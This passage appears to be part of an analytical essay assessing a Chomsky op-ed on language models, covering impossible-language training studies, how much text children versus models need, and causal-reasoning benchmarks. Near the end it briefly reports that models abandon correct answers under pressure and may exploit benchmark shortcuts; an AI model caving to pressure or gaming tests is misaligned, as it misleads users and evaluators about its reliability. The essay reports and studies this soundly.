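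GPT-2 learned the counting rule and seems to have handled it with the same mechanisms as the natural rule. Kallini and colleagues describe this as a natural solution to an unnatural pattern, but Chomsky's defenders could also cite it in his support.

### More languages, and a different result

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, also trained GPT-2 from scratch but tested eight languages besides English: Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language with six rules, giving 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible version of it. The real language had the lower average perplexity in 28 of them. Tossing a fair coin 54 times would give a split at least that uneven about 89% of the time.

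The results varied widely by rule. When each pair of neighbouring words changed places, the real language was easier in eight of the nine cases. When the whole sentence was reversed, or only the first and third words changed places, the real language was easier in just two of the nine. Without those two rules, the count would be 24 out of 36. Swapping the first and third words leaves most of a long sentence unchanged, so near-identical results are unsurprising. Complete reversal keeps neighbouring words together, and Kallini and colleagues had already remarked that it might seem syntactically plausible, although it would badly disrupt how pronouns refer back to earlier words.

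Ziv and colleagues also found that GPT-2 did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. Russian and Italian, along with all their altered versions, were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages. Perplexity varied far more between real languages than between a language and its impossible variants. This comparison is harder to interpret because, as Ziv and colleagues acknowledge, the way a program divides text into units affects perplexity and may put languages with many word endings at a disadvantage. Comparisons within a language don't have that problem.

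The two studies may have disagreed even about English because they trained their models differently. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia instead of BabyLM, split the text at spaces, and did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, as Kallini and colleagues had. They concede that such choices could reverse the results. Their reported computing time, about 81 hours at roughly an hour per model, is just enough to train each of the 81 models once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary from run to run. Still, they fairly argue that a measure of what is natural for a model should not depend on settings like these.

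The results of a third study, *Anything goes?* by Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), fall between those of the other two. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) report in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* that the study used the same texts translated into many languages and found that models could mostly tell a real language from impossible versions of it. But some real languages were harder for the models than impossible versions of others, and the models did not distinguish real word orders from ones that are merely rare or unattested. Leivada and colleagues add that impossible Italian had slightly lower perplexity than real Italian.

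These results suggest that GPT-2 has a bias, but one that doesn't match the distinction linguists draw between possible and impossible languages. Rules that separate neighbouring words make a language harder for it to learn. A rule that reverses the sentence or moves a marker a few places along makes little difference, and whether it makes the language slightly harder or easier can depend on the language or the training method.

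Leivada and colleagues instead tested whether eight models that had already been trained treat ungrammatical English differently from English that is odd in other ways. They started with 50 sentences and changed the ending of each in four ways. For "John was craving a glass of cold water", the new endings were the ungrammatical "water cold", the strange "cold tears", the nonsensical "cold laptops" and the normal "cold beer".

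All eight models gave higher surprisal to each of the three odd endings than to the normal one. But every model also gave higher surprisal to the nonsensical endings than to the ungrammatical ones. Seven models showed no significant difference between the ungrammatical endings and the merely strange ones, and the eighth gave higher surprisal to the strange ones. Surprisal alone therefore can't show that a model has recognised a breach of grammar.

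This is a good reason to be careful with surprisal, but it is little evidence about whether models learn impossible languages easily. Surprisal combines everything that makes a phrase unlikely, and a model could represent grammar separately inside the network without that showing up in its surprisal. Leivada and colleagues themselves think the op-ed goes too far when it calls the programs incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible, because the models assign low probability to patterns missing from their training text.

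### What makes a language hard for a model

Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2's bias comes from information locality, the tendency of words that help to predict each other to stand close together. Real languages have this property. Shuffling words within a wide window destroys much of it, while reversing them leaves it intact. That would explain most of the ranking they found.

McInnerney and colleagues tested the idea with artificial languages of only six symbols. They generated several separate streams of symbols and interleaved them, taking one symbol from each stream in turn. As a result, a symbol's immediate neighbors were useless for predicting it, and the symbols that did help were further back, at a distance the researchers could set. For comparison, they placed the same streams one after another, which kept the helpful symbols close by.

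GPT-2 learned both kinds of language to within 1% of the best possible score at every distance McInnerney and colleagues tried. It took much longer to learn the interleaved ones, and the delay generally grew with the distance. A model that fills in gaps using the words on both sides showed no such delay. The researchers suggest that the bias may come from predicting text in order, one word at a time, which is also how people hear speech. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only a possibility, and the test languages, which have six symbols, are far simpler than English.

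Their result shows that GPT-2 eventually learned these local and non-local languages equally well, but not equally easily. Whether it learned them with "equal facility" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to final performance or ease of learning. The second meaning is closer to the ordinary sense of "facility" and to Chomsky's comparison with children, who are supposed to find real languages easy.

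Differences in design may also explain why the 2020 experiment and the first GPT-2 study disagreed. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 and LSTMs on reversed English and on a language that puts "not" at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of sentences with an odd number. On 10,000 simple computer-generated sentences, GPT-2 did clearly worse with both impossible languages. On BabyLM, its final perplexity works out to about 17 for English, 15 for the odd-and-even rule and 34 for reversed English. The LSTMs showed only small differences between the languages.

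This fits the idea that transformers have a bias the older networks lack. But Wang and Ma trained each model only once, and they warn against drawing statistical conclusions. Their large gap for reversed English also conflicts with the small one that Kallini and colleagues found over five runs, so it may be partly due to chance or the training settings.

### Larger models

Nearly all of this work uses GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was already four years old when the op-ed appeared. Researchers can cheaply train a small model dozens of times from a random start. Doing the same with a leading model would be enormously expensive, so researchers have done the least testing on the models most relevant to the op-ed's claims about "always" and "cannot."

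The exception is *Scaling Makes It Possible*, by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on altered versions of about 10 million words from BabyLM. The figures below show how much higher the perplexity was for each impossible language than for its natural counterpart.

| Rule | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
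|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every second piece first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversal from a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

With complete reversal, the gap was 1.1% for GPT-2, and the Llama model did very slightly better on reversed text than on normal text.

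These figures appear to support Chomsky's prediction to Marcus. The larger models are better at both English and the impossible languages, and the gap between the two narrows for every rule that a reader could undo. With the random shuffle, however, the gap grew with size within the Llama family and was larger in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the smallest one. This would be expected if the better models learn more from word order, which the shuffle destroys.

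However, the larger models had already trained on trillions of words of ordinary text, and they had probably seen BabyLM material such as Project Gutenberg books and simple Wikipedia articles. A model that already knows English may only have to learn how to rearrange it, which is closer to an adult learning a code than to a child learning a first language. Jia and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing gaps to a shift from relying on grammar to relying on meaning, but their perplexity figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

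The newer models also differ from GPT-2 in their earlier training, so comparing them with it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The Qwen models had all trained on the same amount of text, and among them the gap narrows less regularly as size increases. For the fixed shuffle, it stayed at about 22% from half a billion parameters to 7 billion and fell to 17% only in the largest model. For the late verb marker, it was only 2.2% even in the smallest model, so most of the improvement over GPT-2 on that rule can't be due to size alone.

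### People and impossible rules

The comparison also needs evidence about people, which is scarce because no researcher could ethically raise a child in an impossible language. Linguists infer what children cannot learn mainly from features that no known language has, along with a few experiments on adults.

One of the earliest of these experiments involved Christopher, a man with a remarkable gift for languages but impaired general reasoning. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues reported teaching him Epun, an invented language with both natural and unnatural rules, and comparing him with a group of ordinary adults. According to Mitchell and Bowers, everyone mastered the natural rules. The ordinary adults eventually learned to make a sentence negative by reversing the subject and verb, an unnatural rule that involved grammatical structure, but Christopher did not. Nobody learned to mark emphasis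 on the third word of a sentence, whatever that word was. Smith and colleagues concluded that Christopher relied only on his intact language ability, while the others could also use general problem-solving.

Musso and colleagues (2003) got a different result with German speakers learning altered versions of Italian and Japanese. In these versions, reversing a statement turned it into a question, and adding a word after the third word made it negative. The participants learned these rules as well as the real ones. Futrell and Mahowald report that accuracy in impossible Italian reached a similar level, at a similar rate, to accuracy in real Italian, though participants responded faster to the natural rules. Brain scans showed that activity in Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, rose as people learned the natural rules but fell as they got better at the impossible ones.

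This result is awkward for anyone who defines an impossible language as one that people can't learn. But in his email to Marcus, Chomsky made an exception for languages that people might acquire "maybe as puzzles". The Germans could have solved the impossible rules as puzzles while learning the natural ones as language, and the scans give some support to that reading.

But if people can learn an impossible language accurately and still count as having a boundary, a model's accuracy alone can't show that it lacks one. The evidence would have to come from how the model learns or what happens inside it, and on that the findings somewhat favour Chomsky. The brain scans suggest that people handle possible and impossible rules differently, whereas GPT-2 tracked number in much the same way under natural and counting rules. The comparison is loose, because a brain region's activity and the position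 of information in a network are very different measurements.

### What each side concludes

Bowers and Mitchell argue that finding even one impossible language that a model learns easily shows that it lacks the biases Chomsky attributes to children. They say GPT-2's struggles with other impossible languages prove very little, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method can do well on every kind of data. They consider the fixed shuffle a particularly unsuitable test because it has a separate random order for each sentence length, so it is really many languages in one. They add that models need far more text than children do.

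Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the first GPT-2 study, reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe it. Bowers and Mitchell say it reported two impossible languages as harder than English, but every impossible version was harder than its natural counterpart. Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a model doesn't have to fail at every impossible language to be informative about learning, and that the experiment with impossible Italian makes it unclear whether people would meet that standard. They are interested in which biases help a learner with real languages. Those biases could be preferences that evidence can overcome, and they could be useful for tasks other than language, whereas Chomsky's account requires firmer limits that are specific to language.

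Bowers and Mitchell are right that GPT-2's difficulty learning a few impossible languages doesn't make it a good model of a child. But their argument defends a weaker claim than the op-ed's, which is that models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility." The op-ed doesn't limit that claim to some impossible languages, so a single one that is reliably harder for models to learn than possible languages, for reasons other than noise, is enough to contradict it.

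Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, doubt that either outcome could settle how much of human language is innate. Engineers have spent years discarding designs that did badly with language and developing those that did well, and GPT-2 is a product of that selection. Its preference for English over shuffled English therefore doesn't show what a learner without any bias towards language would do. A failure to match people would be equally inconclusive, because the engineers were trying to build something useful, not to imitate a child.

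Chemla and Nefdt also point out that models trained on ordinary English learn things that no English speaker does. Researchers have found strings of words that are nonsense to a person but make a model name a country's capital more reliably than a normal English question does. Chemla and Nefdt count this as a kind of impossible language that the model learned along with a real one. It is strong evidence that models generalise differently from English speakers, though it doesn't bear on how easily models learn a counting rule.

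### Equal ease and the human boundary

The op-ed's sentence makes two claims, one about how easily models learn and one about whether they share a human limit. Taken literally, as a statement about all impossible languages, "equal facility" is *refuted*. The random shuffle should not count, and the fixed shuffle is open to Bowers and Mitchell's objection, but GPT-2 also had more trouble with single, simple rules that break up neighbouring words. Even Ziv and colleagues, whose overall result favours Chomsky, found that swapping neighbouring words made the language harder to learn in eight cases out of nine.

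A fairer version of the claim covers only the rules linguists usually give as examples, such as reversing a sentence or counting words. This version is *contested*. Kallini and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for English, but in the wider set of languages the advantage was often missing or reversed. No published experiment has yet compared a counting rule with a phrase-based rule over the same distance. Someone who thinks a gap of a few per cent is negligible could reasonably say Chomsky was close to right.

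The op-ed denies that models share the human boundary between possible and impossible languages. As a statement about performance, this is *borne out* if the boundary is the one Chomsky describes. GPT-2 learned to place a marker by counting, which Chomsky says no child could do in the normal way. The model has more difficulty when a rule separates words that belong together, but the difficulty increases gradually, with no jump where linguists say impossible languages begin. The evidence that children have such a boundary is indirect, so the verdict is more informative about models than about people.

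Chomsky's prediction that better models would also improve at impossible languages is *borne out* by the one study of larger models, but those models had already been trained on ordinary text, which weakens the evidence. A better test would be to train models of several sizes from scratch on the same counting language and see whether the gap closes as size increases.

The claim that these programs are "by design, unlimited" in what they can learn is *contested* on the in-principle reading. GPT-2's design favours some languages over others, and its preference for keeping related words close together matches a property of human language. But this preference only slows the model's learning of languages that violate it, while Chomsky's argument requires a limit that makes some languages impossible to learn. Linguists disagree about whether children have such a limit or only stronger preferences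 than GPT-2 has.

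## How much data children and models need, and what models show about human language

Chomsky argues that children are born with limits on what they can learn, mainly on the grounds that they hear too little language to work out its grammar otherwise. The op-ed contrasts a child, who builds a grammar from "minuscule data", with ChatGPT, which takes in "hundreds of terabytes".

### Counting the words

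Estimates of how many words a child hears agree fairly well. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 30,000 words a day from a 1995 study by Hart and Risley. That comes to about 11 million words a year, or 55 million by age five. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five, the age at which several studies suggest children process syntax much as adults do. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told Stanford Engineering that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words.

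Frank put the training data at 500 billion words for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 series. Later models use far more. Ziv and colleagues list about 9 trillion word pieces for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Companies rarely publish how much data they use to train their leading models.

| Learner | Words or word pieces | Multiple of a five-year-old's total |
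|---|---|---|
| Child at 16 months | 15 million | 0.3 |
| Child at five years | 50 million | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 160 |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 10,000 |
| Llama 3.2 | 9 trillion | 180,000 |

Many words are split into more than one piece, so the multiples for GPT-2 and Llama are somewhat too high. Even so, a child hearing 30,000 words a day would need hundreds of thousands of years to hear all of Llama's training text.

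"Hundreds of terabytes" was probably an overestimate for text. An English word and the space after it take about six bytes, so GPT-3's 500 billion words come to about three terabytes. A five-year-old's 50 million words would fill about 300 megabytes, or some 500 long novels. That is minuscule only compared with a model's training data, but the op-ed was making that comparison.

The ratios don't measure how much text a model needs to learn grammar, because a chatbot also learns facts, computer code and dozens of other languages from the same text. They also leave out what a child gets besides words, such as tone of voice, gestures and the sight of what someone is talking about. A better test is to give a model about as many words as a child hears and see how much grammar it learns.

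### Models trained on child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, does roughly this. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Much of the testing uses BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical sentence and one that breaks a single rule, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

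GPT-BERT had the best result that Bazin and colleagues found, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models in the 2025 contest did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But no new entry in the 100-million-word contest beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces that the next round adds Dutch and Chinese.

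A model can learn much of ordinary English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Wilcox et al. (2025) drew that conclusion from the first contest, but added that the models don't yet learn as people plausibly could. For example, the 2025 rules let entrants go through their text ten times, so a model in the larger contest could process a billion words in all, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. GPT-BERT also learned partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word and is closer in design to ChatGPT, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

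Speech to children made up only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text, which may not have mattered much. When other researchers trained GPT-2 on 4.3 million words, its BLiMP score was the same whether the words came from conversation with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to the kind of language it gets. The inference is reasonable but not secure because, as they acknowledge, Tsimane children in the Bolivian Amazon learn their language even though adults speak very little to them when they are young.

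Wilkins (August 2026) reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that infants still learn far more efficiently than chatbots. The article draws on an MIT Technology Review feature based on interviews with several researchers, including Frank, and not on a new experiment. Frank said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but that with GPT-2 trained on 30 million words "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". A similar 2025 report, *Brains over Bots* from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, publicised a paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that sets out a framework for explaining how children acquire language.

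Frank's remark is compatible with the BabyLM scores, because picking the better of two sentences is much easier than holding a conversation. Charpentier and colleagues decided against testing the small models with prompts, because models with so little training can't reliably pick up a task from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion word pieces. Much of the extra text in a chatbot's training may therefore go towards abilities other than grammar.

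Researchers have also begun to train networks on sound. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports on a network that learned from recordings of infants' surroundings and whose vocabulary grew much as children's does. *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026) describes one that learned no words until it could go back over what it had already heard. If children's brains do something similar, the repeated passes in the BabyLM contests are less unfair than they look. However, both reports are about learning words rather than grammar, which is the subject of Chomsky's argument.

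### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists call that argument the poverty of the stimulus. The usual example is how English forms questions:

1. Speakers turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Can the boy who is singing dance?" They move "can", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?"
2. With a short sentence such as "The boy can dance", both rules give the same question, so most of what children hear fits either rule.
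3. Children rarely hear the longer questions that would tell the two rules apart.
4. Children nevertheless arrive at the rule based on clauses, and they don't seem to give the other one serious consideration.
5. Something other than the data must therefore steer them. Chomsky's answer is an inborn constraint that is specific to language.

Linguists have argued for decades about how rarely children hear the sentences that would distinguish the right rule from the wrong ones. Any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, so every learner needs some bias. The argument's last step, which concludes that this bias must be specific to language, is the most vulnerable. If a model without such a bias learned the right rule from what a child hears, the argument would lose its force. A model's failure would be weaker evidence, since the model might lack something else that children have.

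So far the small models mostly fail. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) introduced PoSH-Bench, a set of sentence pairs that test the constructions linguists use in this argument. According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 65% on it after training on 10 million words. It did little better than chance on questions like the one about the singing boy, and training it on more text did not help.

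Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic. They point to a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, which reused data from an earlier experiment. Networks in that experiment had learned to move the first auxiliary, but networks trained on the same data with a more realistic method learned the rule based on clauses. A network can therefore develop a bias toward structural rules without having one built in. But the study did not use speech to children, so it doesn't show that a child's data would be enough.

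### A question with two gaps

Ziv and colleagues tested a rarer kind of wh-movement (moving a question phrase to the front), in which one phrase fills two gaps. In "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?", "which boy" fills the gaps after "hated" and "loved". Putting a name in just one of those gaps makes the question ungrammatical, as in "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved Ann yesterday?"

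The researchers gave eight models the question up to "loved" and checked whether "yesterday" or "Ann" got the higher probability. They tested 10,000 such pairs and another 10,000 built on sentences like "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where "who" is both the person John is talking to and the person who will be annoyed. Seven of the eight models, all but Llama, rated the ungrammatical version more probable in the vast majority of pairs. These included GPT-2, whose training text would take a child 730 years to hear.

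Children get almost no direct evidence for another rule the models were tested on. English speakers accept "Who did you say that Sue loves?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" An earlier study of 11,308 utterances spoken to children found two questions of the acceptable type and none of the other. Again, all the models except Llama strongly preferred the wrong version.

Ziv and colleagues call their test extremely lenient because a model passes if it gives the right word even a slightly higher probability than the wrong one. But the test is quite strict in another way, because a name is much more common than "yesterday" after "Mary loved" in ordinary English. A model might have learned that "which boy" makes a name less likely there and still fail because it ranks the name first. Comparing each question with a version without "which boy" would show whether the model had learned part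 of the rule.

Llama's designers gave it no grammar of English, so whatever it knows about double gaps came from general-purpose learning applied to text. Its success is evidence against the idea that nobody could learn such patterns without an inborn grammar, but not against the claim that a child couldn't learn them from five years of conversation.

The op-ed's contrast between children and programs is *borne out* as a statement about performance. GPT-3 was trained on about 10,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, and later models were trained on even more. No model trained on a child-sized amount of text speaks like a five-year-old. Whether this gap is unavoidable in principle is *contested*. After training on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scores within a few points of individual people on common grammar, but small models do badly on the rare constructions that Chomsky's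 argument depends on. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models neither refute the argument nor show that universal grammar is necessary.

### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models had already undermined virtually every strong claim for innate language. A model is trained only to predict text and isn't taught grammar, but it predicts better if it tracks grammatical structure, such as which noun a distant verb belongs to. Researchers examining these networks found patterns that resemble the tree diagrams linguists draw. Piantadosi concluded that a learner can discover grammar from text without the rules and principles that Chomsky's school considered necessary.

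He also argued that a trained model is itself a theory of language. He imagined a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who writes one formula to cover both:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Here F is the force, r is the distance and α is an adjustable number. The measurements support the second theory if they fit best when α is close to 0, and the first if they fit best when α is close to 1, so fitting α amounts to choosing between the theories. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so on this view training it means searching a huge space of theories for one that fits the text.

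The analogy works best for the claim that a network can contain a theory nobody wrote down. But the physicist knows what each value of α means, whereas Piantadosi concedes that researchers don't deeply understand the representations inside a language model. Also, a model fitted to hundreds of billions of words may describe written English very well but explain little about how a child learns to speak it.

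Ziv and colleagues add that a theory of language should separate what is correct from what is likely. People often say things like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" by mistake, and will agree that the sentence is wrong. A language model directly supplies only probabilities, and it is unclear whether anything inside it marks the sentence as an error.

Their other objection is that models have nothing like the split between competence and performance, because more time should not change how a model handles sentences that overload people's memory. This objection looks weaker for reasoning models, since Amouyal and colleagues found that GPT-5 did much better on difficult sentences when it had more time to think.

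Chomsky answered Piantadosi in the April 2023 interview with Mirfakhraie. He said that very young children have mastered the basic principles of their language, well beyond what shows in their speech. He also cited Charles Yang's statistical studies of the language available to children. A few words make up most of what anyone says, and most words are rare, so even a child who hears millions of sentences will never hear most of the possible combinations of words. Chomsky thought it "absurd beyond discussion" that systems trained on astronomical amounts of data could help explain this.

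Chomsky nevertheless relied mainly on impossible languages to argue that models cannot in principle shed light on acquisition, and he treated the amount of data as a minor point. Later evidence has favoured the data argument. Experiments with altered English contradict the literal version of his claim about impossible languages, while models still learn from vastly more data than children do.

### Strings and structure

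In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) side with Chomsky and call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that language models analyze strings of words probabilistically, an approach that goes back to the mathematician Andrei Markov's 1913 study of vowels and consonants in Pushkin. They describe human language as a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, which determine meaning.

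Bolhuis and colleagues also compare the 70 megawatts reportedly needed to run xAI's computing centre in Memphis with the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses. This difference in energy use has no bearing on whether a network represents clauses. Their argument from child development is better. Children go through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't use, and Bolhuis and colleagues see nothing like this in the way models learn. If they are right, models are a poor explanation of how children learn language, even if they end up with some of the same knowledge.

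Futrell and Mahowald, whose work Bolhuis and colleagues were criticising, call the argument from strings the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument is that language models can't capture grammar because they learn statistically from strings, and Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple statistics about neighbouring words can't capture it. Futrell and Mahowald object that what a system learns from doesn't determine what it can represent. Children, for example, learn from sound waves but can represent more than sounds.

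Probability and hierarchy are compatible too. Linguists can write a grammar that builds every sentence as a tree and attaches a probability to each rule, for example to each way of forming a noun phrase. Such a grammar also assigns a probability to every string. Experiments can test whether a particular network has learned anything like it. Futrell and Mahowald think the evidence from inside the networks shows that models represent hierarchical structure.

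Resnik, a critic of Futrell and Mahowald, asked them to imagine aliens who learned to write by reading everything people have ever written, and asked why anyone would expect the aliens' brains to work like ours. They reply by imagining dolphins who are scientists and have never seen a shark. Dolphins find prey by echolocation, while sharks sense electric fields, so the dolphins would learn a lot from studying a shark, including which of their ideas about hunting applied only to dolphins. On this modest defence, models are useful for comparison even if they don't resemble people and can't replace linguistic theory.

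Chomsky's claim that the models cannot in principle shed light on language acquisition is *contested*, and it is hard to defend in its absolute form. Researchers can train a small model on a chosen set of sentences and see what it learns, which they can't do with a child. Ziv and colleagues, who favour strong inborn biases, use models this way. They think the models' help is "quite limited" at present, but they treat the failures on double gaps as support for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Success on the same test would then have to weaken that argument.

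## Causal explanation, counterfactuals and impossible events

Chomsky and colleagues treat a grammar as one kind of explanation. They argue more broadly that language models cannot explain anything, and they use a falling apple as an example.

An explanation of the fall must add a cause and a counterfactual to the description or prediction. The op-ed accepts either the force of gravity or the curvature of space-time as the cause, and says an explanation can count as thinking even if it is wrong.

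Researchers often test causal reasoning using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels. Association is about what tends to go with what, intervention is about what would happen if somebody did something, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. The op-ed's example of a prediction, that the apple will fall if the hand holding it opens, is a claim about an intervention. A program that could make such predictions reliably would already have some causal knowledge, so the line between prediction and explanation is less sharp than the op-ed suggests.

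The complaint also covers three abilities that need different tests: stating an explanation people already know, answering an unfamiliar counterfactual question, and working out a law from data. Most adults can say why apples fall and what an apple would do without gravity, but hardly anyone could have worked out the law of gravity from a table of planetary positions.

### Stating a known explanation

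Language models could already state known explanations in 2023. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) judged that the models could answer causal questions like a panel of experts when the causal knowledge already existed. They thought the models could not yet discover new knowledge and were not yet precise enough for high-stakes decisions.

*Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual objection, which is that models can repeat causal knowledge from their training text without understanding the causes involved. That may well be true of a chatbot's answer about the apple, but most people also learned about gravity from a teacher or a book. *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*, a blog post published on the same day as the op-ed, acknowledges that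 ChatGPT had not rediscovered Newton's laws but says there is no reason why causal explanation should be impossible for every model of this kind.

The op-ed also argues, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, that scientists seek powerful but improbable theories, such as Einstein's, while a language model selects whatever is most probable. This mixes up two kinds of probability. Einstein's theory may have been improbable as a guess about the universe, but "mass bends space-time" is a very probable sentence in a physics textbook, and a language model learns the second kind of probability. The argument is stronger against the idea that a model could have come up with the theory in 1915.

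If the op-ed means that these programs cannot state causal explanations, its claim is *refuted*, and was already false when the op-ed appeared. The in-principle reading is *not testable as stated* with familiar examples, because someone can recite an explanation in the same words as someone who understands it.

### Answering new counterfactual questions

In spring 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 answered about 92% of a set of everyday counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 98% for people. One question asked what would have happened if a woman who saw a fire had touched it. Answering questions like this takes little more than recitation, since many texts mention that fire burns.

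*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) used altered school mathematics problems to test whether models could tell when a condition was necessary or sufficient for a result. The op-ed's statement that the apple would not have fallen "but for the force of gravity" is a claim of necessity. On 50 problems, the reasoning model o1 did best, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small Llama models did worst.

CLADDER, a widely used test from 2023, is more formal. A program generates its questions from causal diagrams and calculates the answers. The following example has invented numbers, but CLADDER includes questions of this type. Suppose the severity of an illness affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, and nothing else affects both.

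| Chance of recovery | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 40% | 90% |
| Without the drug | 30% | 80% |

Severe cases made up 80% of the people who took the drug and 20% of those who didn't. Would the people who took it have been less likely to recover without it?

Among those who took the drug, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% recovered. Among those who did not, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70% recovered. Someone who only compared the two groups would conclude that the drug does harm. But the question is about what would have happened to the same people without the drug, so the calculation has to keep their mix of severe and mild cases:

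0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%

The answer is yes. Without the drug, their chance of recovery would have been 40% instead of 50%.

Reasoning models now regularly score over 90% on CLADDER. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that this proves little, because the program that generates the questions leaves shortcuts in them. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer questions of the kind worked through here. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, averaged 87% across all the question types using only superficial features of the text. Many copies of CLADDER are also online, so newer models may have learned the shortcuts in training.

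Clarke and colleagues then removed parts of the questions. Without the background story and causal diagram, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even when the questions lacked the numbers needed to calculate an answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never did after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

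This is strong evidence that a high score on CLADDER doesn't demonstrate causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason causally. A person without the diagram would probably also compare the two remaining numbers, and could often guess an answer from knowing what usually causes what. The "hard-working" result is more difficult to explain this way.

The same models did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a separate set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. They scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLADDER got 79.1%. But the prompts asked for one-word answers, which may have made the models less likely to work through the problems.

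Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked 220 open questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. A good answer might trace how mobile internet would have spread more slowly and what people would have carried instead. Answers can fail by skipping the steps in between or by assuming again that everyone has a smartphone. A grading program broke each answer into causal links and checked whether the text supported them. It also marked the answer against a list of requirements written for that question.

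OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Gaps in the chain of causes were the most common fault in every model's weaker answers. GPT-5.5 stuck to the premise better than the others, drifting from it in 14.5% of its weaker answers, compared with 30% to 39% for the rest.

A score of 64.6 doesn't mean that 64.6% of the answers were right, and it can't be judged good or bad without human answers marked on the same scale. The grader, GPT-5.4, was also an OpenAI model and could have favoured GPT-5.5. But its final scores followed those of human judges fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the human judges.

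*SocialReasonBench* (2026) also tested people, who scored roughly 85% to 93% on each of seven skills in understanding videos of social situations. GPT-4o scored 85% on recognising intentions but only 50% on counterfactual questions. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it may have misinterpreted parts of the videos.

In *CausalT5k*, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe failures that a single accuracy figure would hide. Models mistake a correlation for the result of an intervention, abandon a correct answer under pressure, or answer when the evidence doesn't settle the question. People make all these mistakes too, but a chatbot's fluent explanation can make them harder to notice.

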